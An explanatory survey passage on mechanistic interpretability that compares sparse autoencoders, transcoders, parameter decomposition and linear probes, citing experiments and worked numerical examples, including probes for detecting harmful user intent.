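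Chen and colleagues' algorithm has no sparsity penalty. Instead, it adjusts each latent's bias during training to keep the latent from activating too often or not at all. If the data follow the assumed model and meet the theorem's conditions, the algorithm recovers all the features. Chen and colleagues also developed a practical variant and tested it on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The variant matched the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and its latents were more consistent across runs than TopK's. The proof doesn't show that these latents are the model's features, because nobody knows whether the model's activations satisfy the assumptions, which circles and dense components would violate.

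In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a best dictionary for one kind of sparse autoencoder and show that it can give the wrong latent values even though it consists of the true feature directions. They assume independent features that are either zero or positive, overlapping directions arranged in opposite pairs or polygons, and at least as many latents as features. Their autoencoder uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding, with no biases or sparsity penalty.

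In the first example, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, while the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing. In another example, three features with the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 form a triangle in a plane, and the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0.

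The errors in these examples come as much from how the layer stores features as from the SAE. In the opposite pair, the layer keeps only the difference between the two values, 0.2, and no method could recover 1.0 and 0.8 from that. In the triangle, the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation vector as the true values. A better search would return those values, which are still wrong. The examples have every feature active at once, which is when superposition works worst.

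At the other extreme, Cui and colleagues proved that the true directions are optimal as the features become so sparse that almost every input has at most one. The proof requires only that the directions be at least 90 degrees apart. They also state that this solution is unique when there are exactly as many latents as features, but that seems to need a further assumption. For example, suppose four features lie in a plane, in two opposite pairs at right angles. With ReLU latents, any two perpendicular axes and their opposites rebuild every vector exactly, whatever their angle to the true features, so reconstruction error alone can't identify the true directions. Limiting the SAE to one active latent would rule out the wrong axes, because they need two to rebuild a feature.

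As a remedy, Cui and colleagues also propose giving less weight to errors in the more polysemantic dimensions of the activation. This made latents more monosemantic in their experiments.

### What training finds

In a research agenda published in 2026, Lionel Levine proved that for one parent and one child, the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the merged direction, as in the absorption example. The proof assumes that an exact search chooses the latent values. Like other theorems about the best possible dictionary, it leaves open whether training finds that dictionary. Levine also specified an experiment to map when SAEs recover many known features and when they merge or split them.

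In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 3,300 SAEs on data with 256 features along random directions in 64 dimensions. On average, between four and eight features were active at a time. Plascencia varied the share of features in parent-child pairs, the strength of the L1 penalty and the number of latents (128, 256 or 512), and trained SAEs from 20 starting points for each of the 165 combinations.

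A run counted as a full recovery if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A merge was a latent very close to a blend of two features, and a split was a feature with two or more latents above 0.95. None of the 3,300 SAEs recovered the full dictionary or contained a merge. A third of them could not have recovered the full dictionary, because they had only 128 latents for 256 features, but the others had enough. Even in the best combination, only 4.6% of the features had a matching latent. Splits occurred only with 512 latents, in at most 30% of the runs for any combination.

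The SAEs had settled into what Plascencia calls a diffuse phase. The same phase appeared in a further 200 SAEs, which were trained on the whole dataset at every step, as Levine had specified. Their reconstructions were almost perfect, yet the median cosine similarity between a feature and its closest latent averaged only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. The SAEs with 256 latents used roughly 75 to 120 of them per input to represent a handful of features. In the best-aligned setting with 256 latents, doubling the training time raised the median cosine similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Changing the share of parent-child pairs made little difference, so absorption was not the main problem in these SAEs.

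The result is a strong reason not to treat good reconstruction as evidence of recovery, but it is weaker evidence about SAEs in general. Eight active features is a lot for 64 dimensions, since the width results for one-step readouts suggest that so many need several hundred. Plascencia also used only one random set of feature directions and the original L1 design, without any method for reviving dead latents. It is still unknown whether TopK, Matryoshka or Tree SAEs would recover more of the same features. Testing this would probably take little compute, since training all 3,300 SAEs took less than 30 hours of GPU time.

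## Separating the computation instead of the activations

Even a perfect dictionary of a layer's activations would leave out how the network computed them. It might show that a latent for Korean text is active on some token, but not which weights made it active or how later layers use it. Ablating the latent shows its overall effect on the output, but not the steps in between. Researchers have tried to find those steps by replacing a layer with a simpler one that computes the same thing, and by dividing the network's own weights into parts.

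### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as an SAE. But instead of rebuilding the activations that it reads, it predicts the output y that an MLP layer computes from them. With ŷ for the prediction and f for the latent values, the loss is

loss = |y − ŷ|² + λ × penalty(f)

For example, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents to replace a layer of 1,024 neurons. The training penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of the direction it writes, which serves the same purpose as fixing the lengths at 1 in an SAE.

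Each latent reads the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another. The strength of the connection between an earlier and a later latent, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the earlier latent's writing direction and the later latent's reading direction. If the first writes along (0.6, 0.8) and the second reads along (1, 0.5), the virtual weight is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so an activation of 3 in the first adds 3 to the second's input. The virtual weight does not depend on the model's input, whereas the effect of one SAE latent on another usually passes through an MLP layer and depends on what else is active there.

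This is more complicated in real models because most of them rescale the residual stream by an amount that varies with the input, and attention determines which tokens' information moves where. Researchers therefore often hold the rescaling and the attention pattern fixed for a single prompt and draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output.

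A cross-layer transcoder shortens these graphs. Each latent reads the stream at one layer but helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate writing direction for each. The loss sums the prediction errors of all layers. If a network strengthens the same feature in five successive layers, ordinary transcoders need a chain of five latents, while a cross-layer transcoder may need only one. This makes the graph easier to read, but it no longer shows that the network strengthened the feature over five layers.

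Crosscoders read the activations of several layers at once and rebuild all of them from one shared list of latents, so a feature that persists across layers can appear as a single latent. They can also read two models, such as one model before and after further training, and a latent that helps rebuild the activations of only one model points to a difference between them. But a standard crosscoder rebuilds the same activations it reads, so it describes what the layers share but not how one layer computes the next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accordingly present crosscoders as a tool for analysing features and cross-layer transcoders as a tool for analysing circuits.

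### Errors in the replacement

A transcoder's predictions are never exact, and the errors build up when transcoders replace several layers at once. The first replacement slightly changes the stream, so the second receives an input the original network would not have produced. A latent near its threshold may then switch on or off. Suppose each replacement adds a new error of 0.1 and enlarges the error it receives by 20%. If all the errors point in the same direction, the total is 0.54 after four layers and about 4 after twelve.

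Adding the missing part, y − ŷ, back after each layer avoids the build-up. Turner and colleagues did this with their transcoder, which made the combined model's output exact. But no latent explains the part they added back, so an exact output does not mean the explanation is complete.

A transcoder can also produce the right output through a different computation from the network's. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the replacement is usually much wider than the original layer and often uses another nonlinearity, so it can carry out computations that the original could not. In the hand-designed AND layer, for instance, each neuron helps to compute many pairs, but a transcoder could use one latent per pair. That would correctly describe what the layer computes without showing how its neurons jointly compute the pairs.

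Transcoders also split features. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion, and further checks confirmed that the extra ones were mostly fragments of existing latents. Predicting a layer's output well is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence that a transcoder follows the network's computation.

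### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the network's existing weights into components, so it needs no replacement layer. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible must be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input, and each must be as simple as possible.

The storage toy model is an easy case. For three features arranged in a triangle, the columns of its matrix W are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). W can be written as the sum of three components, each of which keeps one column and sets the other two to zero. When only the first feature is active, the components for the other two features multiply zeros, so removing them changes nothing. The method can handle superposition because it allows more components than the hidden vector has numbers, in this case three components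 for two numbers.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, the method estimates each component's influence using gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. It then trains the k most influential components to reproduce the output without the rest. To keep components simple, it penalises the ranks of their matrices, where a matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in its possible outputs. Each component is as large as the whole network, so a hundred components need a hundred times the network's memory.

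The stochastic version instead splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents matter for a given input, and random partial ablations test its predictions. According to the summary of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, this method works on larger models than the earlier version, is less sensitive to training settings and recovers the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately.

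Between them, these methods recovered mechanisms that were spread over several neurons, attention heads or layers, that used features in superposition, or that needed more than one dimension. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Other researchers used the approach to find them in a transformer trained on an artificial version of this task. In all these cases the researchers knew in advance what the methods should find, which they don't in an ordinary language model.

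### Removing components in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the approach to a whole language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It has five steps.

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder, W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ. Subcomponent c reads along v_c and writes along u_c.
2. For every token, predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent. A value of 0 means that it is removable, and 1 means that it is needed. The remainder always counts as removable.
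3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its g and 1. Needed subcomponents stay fully on, while removable ones can have any strength.
4. Run the altered network and compare its predictions with the original's. Do this once with random strengths and once with strengths chosen by a search for the most damaging combination.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the predicted importances to reduce the loss, and repeat:

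loss = β₁ × (error in the worst case found) + β₂ × (error with random strengths) + β₃ × (total importance) + β₄ × (frequency penalty) + β₅ × (size of Δ)

The worst-case search is the main difference from the stochastic version. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unneeded in a simple test. But removing only one changes the output by 3, so if the network has to give the same answer in that case too, the method must count both as needed.

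The same requirement discourages feature splitting. In the earlier example, commas lie at (1, 0.2) and full stops at (1, −0.2). Even if the network treats both the same way, a decomposition could use a separate subcomponent for each, reading along its vector. On a comma, the comma subcomponent would receive 1.04 and produce the full effect by itself. But the full-stop subcomponent would receive 0.96, so leaving it on would almost double the effect. The split therefore raises the loss, because the network must give the same output whether the "unneeded" subcomponent is on, off or in between.

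The frequency penalty deals with the opposite mistake, in which one subcomponent combines two unrelated mechanisms. It multiplies each use of a subcomponent by log₂(1 + n), where n is its number of uses in the batch. A subcomponent used on six tokens receives a penalty of 6 × log₂ 7 = 16.8, while two subcomponents used on three tokens each receive a total penalty of 2 × 3 × log₂ 4 = 12. Despite this penalty, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents still performed two unrelated computations, one when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative, much like the units that represent two features of opposite sign by accident.

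### What VPD found in a language model

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 main weight matrices, but it ended up using only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were needed per token.

The original model's loss was 2.71. With all subcomponents fully on and the remainder removed, the loss was 2.72. With only the needed subcomponents on, it rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. This reduced model would be a poor substitute for the original, but an earlier SAE with 16 million latents raised GPT-4's loss to the level of about 10% of its training while replacing only a single layer.

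Resistance to the worst-case search was weaker. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original's, on a scale where setting all the weight matrices to zero gives 67. The figure was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter a great deal. The researchers don't think complete resistance is the right goal, because a thorough search can exploit tiny leftovers in inactive parts of a network, but they haven't agreed on how much resistance would be enough.

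The test for splitting was more encouraging. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available increased eightfold. This count was stricter than the one that gave 10,000. When all four MLP layers were replaced at once, VPD also did less damage than transcoders with the same number of active elements. That comparison favours VPD because it learns from the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders learn from each layer separately. When the training objectives were matched, VPD no longer did better, though the transcoders tended to do well only on the objective they had trained on.

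VPD can also divide attention layers, which dictionaries of activations have handled less well. Researchers usually study these layers one attention head at a time. One head in this model put most of its attention on the previous token, but VPD found a pair of subcomponents, active on nearly every token, that produced attention to recent tokens in several heads. Ablating one of the two sharply reduced that attention in all of these heads, which is good causal evidence that the computation is spread across them.

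However, a pair that is nearly always active may contain several circuits that the method failed to separate. In a LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter said that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. Parameter decomposition identifies mechanisms by when they can be removed, so it has little information for separating mechanisms that are always needed.

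### Six subcomponents or 150?

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" as the next word with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would support this prediction. Six were enough when they turned off all the others. Four carried information about the princess's gender to the next position, and two responded to the verb. When they also required the prediction to survive combinations of the other subcomponents that could damage it, they needed 150.

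| What happens to the other subcomponents | Probability of "her" with the six | Probability of "her" with the 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Most damaging strengths found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does. This suggests that something is missing, since a faithful explanation should reproduce the model's uncertainty as well as its answer. The six are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress the computations that favour other words. Many published circuits come from tests that turn everything else off, so they may be incomplete in the same way. The 150 subcomponents are not a full explanation either, because the researchers traced only the main pathways through them, and one subcomponent on the gender pathway also responded to scientific text.

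Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether they could use a decomposition to change the model. They looked for subcomponents that were active on the first character of emoticons and rarely elsewhere, then changed the writing direction of one so that it raised the probability of "o", which makes a surprised face such as ":o". They say they chose this task because it looked easy. The edit worked, but a small conventional add-on trained on 947 examples achieved the same effect with fewer side effects. An add-on trained on only ten examples changed less of the text around emoticons than the edit did, but more of the text elsewhere.

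### Larger models

It is unclear how well VPD works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models. A language model was given four examples that activated a component and one that did not, and had to find the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time for VPD's components in Gemma-2-2B, which is the rate for guessing, and 62% of the time for components from their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). VPD's components were also more redundant. On average, the tokens that activated one component overlapped by 44% with those that activated another, compared with 3% for ASPD.

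Cao, Pruinelli and Thai attribute much of the difference to the training signal. VPD's components for an inner matrix are trained partly on the model's final output, which may be many layers away, whereas ASPD's are trained to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. Adding this local goal to VPD improved its components, but they remained worse than ASPD's. ASPD also trains a sparse dictionary of the activations at the same time, and each component is active exactly when its matching latent is. In their scheme, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition in which the same direction determines both whether a component is active and what it reads.

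Without using labels for the steps, ASPD recovered components that match the known steps of a well-studied circuit for choosing the right name in sentences about two people. But it doesn't require that unneeded components be removable in any combination, because tests of that requirement gave mixed or negative results. Its higher scores therefore show that its components are easier for people to describe, but not that they follow the network's computation more closely. Because ASPD ties each component to a dictionary latent, it may also inherit absorption and splitting. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tested single matrices, so the poor result for VPD doesn't rule out better results from decomposing a whole large model.

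### Connections that do no useful work

Even after finding the right latents or components, we would still have to read the connections between them. Suppose five input tokens should each raise one output token and not affect the other four. The ideal table of connections has five 1s and twenty zeros. A network that has to pass everything through a stream of only two numbers can't produce that table. With the toy model's pentagon, each input would also raise two wrong outputs by 0.31 and lower two others by 0.81.

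Such connections are called interference weights. They link interpretable parts of a network through its narrow residual stream, but they are irrelevant or harmful to its predictions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding them was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. A graph for one prompt leaves out connections from latents that are inactive on that prompt, while a description that covers every prompt has to include them all.

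Turner and colleagues built a one-layer transformer to find interference weights in a trained model. It has 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The model does not rescale the stream, so each path between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs has fixed weights. There are 331 million of these virtual weights in total.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. A badly trained transcoder can't be the cause, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

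### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues gave virtual weights two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation at the source and p is the probability that the model gives the output token. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.0002, while a weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.026. The smaller weight is about 130 times as effective, because other paths have already made the first token so unlikely that an extra push hardly matters.

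Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when a weight is removed, so harmful weights have negative scores. It is the more direct test, but it often takes a lot of compute because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Estimating it for a random sample of 7,765 weights took a billion tokens.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" up to second place, behind "T". But the largest weights from a latent for Chinese text did lead to sensible Chinese characters and punctuation. For a latent that mainly responded to the ends of French words, the largest weights led to Arabic script, and ranking by effectiveness removed only some of the harmful weights.

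Effectiveness also helped to explain a latent that activates on line breaks in computer code. Its most effective weights are negative and come from other kinds of white space. They stop the latent from responding to anything but a line break, while attention signals that the text is code. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which could suggest that the latent tracks position, but a second path through attention nearly cancels them.

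Across the whole model, both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, and in each group of paths the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss of 3.38 by only 0.01, and removing the least effective 85% raised it by 0.07.

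That still leaves about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly as many as the original model had, performance suffered badly. A better score would probably not help much, because almost half of the sampled weights had positive average helpfulness. However, the researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, although removing many weights together may do more harm than the separate scores suggest.

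Turner and colleagues conclude that the units are the larger obstacle. Several of their transcoder's latents were still mixed, and the attention heads probably were too. The same connections might need far fewer weights if the units were, for example, parts of speech instead of individual tokens. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the components that parameter decomposition finds, since those also communicate through the stream. Interference is harder to check for in large models, where both scores take too much computation for most kinds of connection. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku between latents that were never active together over millions of tokens. They suspected interference but did not measure whether removing those weights would change the model's loss.

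## Labelled concepts and tests against simpler methods

Researchers have to interpret dictionaries and weight components after training, and there may be no latent or component for the concept they care about. They can instead choose the concept first, collect examples with and without it, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. This supervised approach can't decompose a whole layer, but it takes little compute and provides a baseline for evaluating learned dictionaries.

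### Two ways to find a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means:

w = (average activation vector with the concept) − (average activation vector without it)

A linear probe instead learns a direction w and a constant b that predict the label. For an activation vector h, it estimates the probability that the concept is present as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

and training minimises

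loss = average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others. With either method, the dot product w · h scores a new activation, and adding a multiple of w to the activation steers the model.

Suppose a layer stores "in French" along (1, 0) and "recipe" along (0.6, 0.8), and we want to detect French. If recipes are equally common in the French and English examples, the difference of means is (1, 0), the French direction. If 80% of the French examples but only 20% of the English ones are recipes, the difference also includes 0.6 times the recipe direction, which makes it (1.36, 0.48). In both cases, a well-trained probe finds a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the recipe direction.

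| Text | Activation | Difference of means, balanced examples | Difference of means, correlated examples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, not a recipe | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French, not a recipe | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.36 | 0.8 |
| English recipe | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0 |
| French recipe | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 2.56 | 0.8 |

With correlated examples, the difference of means barely distinguishes an English recipe from ordinary French text. The probe makes no mistakes, but its direction is a poor choice for steering because adding (0.8, −0.6) to an activation adds 1.25 units of French and removes 0.75 units of recipe. Garg and colleagues drew this distinction between the direction that stores a feature and the direction used to read it.

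The probe also fails if the correlation is perfect. If all the French examples are recipes and none of the English ones are, many directions separate the two sets, and the labels don't show whether the probe should detect French or recipes.

A network may also contain information that it never uses. Shi and colleagues describe probes on a chess transformer with random weights. The probes scored 0.89 out of 1 at predicting whether a player could still castle. Castling rights correlate with the move number and the notation, so a probe can predict them from a network that has learned nothing about chess. As with SAE latents, researchers can tell whether the network uses a concept only by changing the activation.

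Makelov and colleagues did this for the task in which GPT-2 small chooses the right name in sentences about two people. Earlier work had identified the relevant properties, so they could build a labelled dictionary with one mean-difference direction for each value of each property. According to Shi and colleagues, activations rebuilt from this dictionary preserved the model's behaviour, and removing the dictionary's part of the activation disrupted that behaviour. SAEs trained on sentences from the task came close to the labelled dictionary. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, although the researchers had spent less effort tuning them.

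### Probes against sparse autoencoders

If an SAE's latents match real concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need fewer labelled examples and be less easily misled by accidental patterns. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a front page. The main experiments used activations from Gemma 2 9B.

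For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those latents. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including a linear probe on the original activations. They chose the best method for each task using separate validation data, so that the test results could not influence the choice. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the candidates improved the test AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

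With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes lowered the average score slightly. Adding them made no meaningful difference with as few as two training examples, or when the positive class made up 5% to 95% of the training examples. The validation procedure doesn't work when labels are wrong or when the test texts differ in kind from the training texts, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with a linear probe in those two cases. The linear probe did better on average in both.

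A plausible description of a latent can mislead. One latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected an English expression rather than the concept of a living room. It detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99, but when the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found something similar. These SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. But the ordinary probes also used only the last token. When they were allowed to combine information from the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

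### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes for a task closer to practical monitoring, which was to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. The training set had about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (texts designed to get around a model's safety training). They then tested the probes on other datasets with new jailbreaks, and on harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters.

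A linear probe on the original activations was almost perfect on the new kinds of prompt, with an AUC of 0.999. Probes using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

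Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. A linear probe trained on the original SAEs' reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the activations, but only 0.002 lower on familiar ones. The reconstruction error therefore seems to contain information that matters for generalisation. Smith and colleagues also considered that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might not help. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

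The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such experiments mainly test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He would not necessarily expect this improvement even with an SAE that decomposed the activations perfectly. His objection is a good reason not to treat the results as a direct measure of how many true features an SAE finds. For someone who needs a detector, though, the linear probe is still simpler and better.

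### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from descriptions of latents in the SAEs being tested, which might seem to favour the SAEs. For each concept, a language model helped to write 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

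For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. The table shows averages across the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
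| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Choosing the latent with labelled examples removed most of the detection gap, so much of it came from the original descriptions. Absorption could also have made some latents miss examples. But counting words worked about as well as the latents chosen with labelled examples, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary alone.

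The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. This may be because a probe's direction can subtract correlated concepts that steering should leave unchanged, as in the example with French recipes. Selecting SAE latents for detection didn't improve steering either.

### Choosing latents by their effects

Later work suggests that *AxBench* underestimated how well SAEs work for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that respond to something in the input from latents that affect the output in an understandable way. Few latents do both well. For example, strongly activating a latent for the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another latent, which scored zero as an input detector, made the model write fluently about someone's hair.

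To find useful latents, Arad and colleagues calculate which tokens a latent's direction should make more likely. They then amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and check whether those tokens become more likely. The method needs no labelled examples. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, steering with only the latents that passed the strictest filter scored 0.546, compared with 0.191 in *AxBench*.

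The filter accounts for only part of the increase, because the same experiment already scored 0.293 without it. On a later layer, filtering raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the test, so filtering doesn't help with those concepts. Prompting scored about 1.07 on both layers.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the latents' automatic descriptions with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched latents to tags by comparing how often each latent was active in posts with and without the tag, and kept only the 50 best matches per site. On several of the sites, steering with the matched latents worked about as well as fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's weights and had averaged 0.615 in *AxBench*. Prompting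 also improved with these simpler labels and still worked better than steering with the latents. The method also depends on labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

*AxBench* therefore underestimated what the best latents can do, but choosing them remains difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering. Here, too, a linear probe can help to choose latents. Those whose directions are similar to the probe's tend to work about equally well, possibly because the SAE has split one concept among them.

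### Random networks

An SAE can also score well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then scored automatic descriptions of the latents.

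The description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in smaller models. As a further control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each token's starting vector with new random noise every time the token appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance.

A possible explanation is that a random network usually still gives every occurrence of "serendipitous" the same starting vector, and the word is rare, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. That latent is sparse and easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing about the word. Heap and colleagues found that latents in random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens. In trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if the concepts were becoming more abstract.

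A high average description score is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. The latents of trained networks may still be meaningful, and a more demanding test can distinguish trained networks from random ones. For transformers trained on chess games, Shi and colleagues report how well the best latents detect known properties of the board. SAEs scored 0.48 on the trained network and 0.11 on a random one, so they had found real chess knowledge. They also missed a lot of it, since linear probes on the trained network scored 0.98.

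### Random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, the directions the latents add stay fixed at their random starting values, and in a second, the directions the latents read do. In a third, the directions the latents add can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The rest of the SAE trains normally.

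The third version came close to ordinary SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores evidently don't depend on the SAE finding accurate directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary will contain some latents that match a given concept by chance. However, a cosine of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to raise its cosine with a feature from 0 to 0.6. The encoder could also learn when each latent should be active.

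The stricter versions did clearly worse on some tests. With the added directions completely fixed, the SAE explained 58% of the variance and scored at most 0.62 on changing facts, but it still detected concepts almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones in Makelov and colleagues' tests on choosing names. Learned directions therefore matter for some interventions, but several popular scores hardly reflect whether the directions were learned.

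In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while three other designs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. This partly answers the question Plascencia's experiment left open about other SAE designs. TopK can do much better than the original design did in that experiment, but it still misses many features when some are much rarer than others.

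### Concepts nobody thought to label

Defenders of SAEs reply that most of these comparisons start with a concept someone has already named. A probe can detect only what its labels specify, whereas a dictionary may reveal something unexpected. The network's version of a concept may also differ from the human one. In the discussion with Marks, one commenter pointed out that a network might represent something close, but not identical, to harmful intent. A probe trained on human labels would miss the difference, even though the network's version might better predict the network's behaviour. The commenter suggested testing how well SAEs predict behaviour, such as whether the model will refuse a request.

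Some of the best evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery comes from the same studies that found them to be poor classifiers. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, and said they might never have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes.

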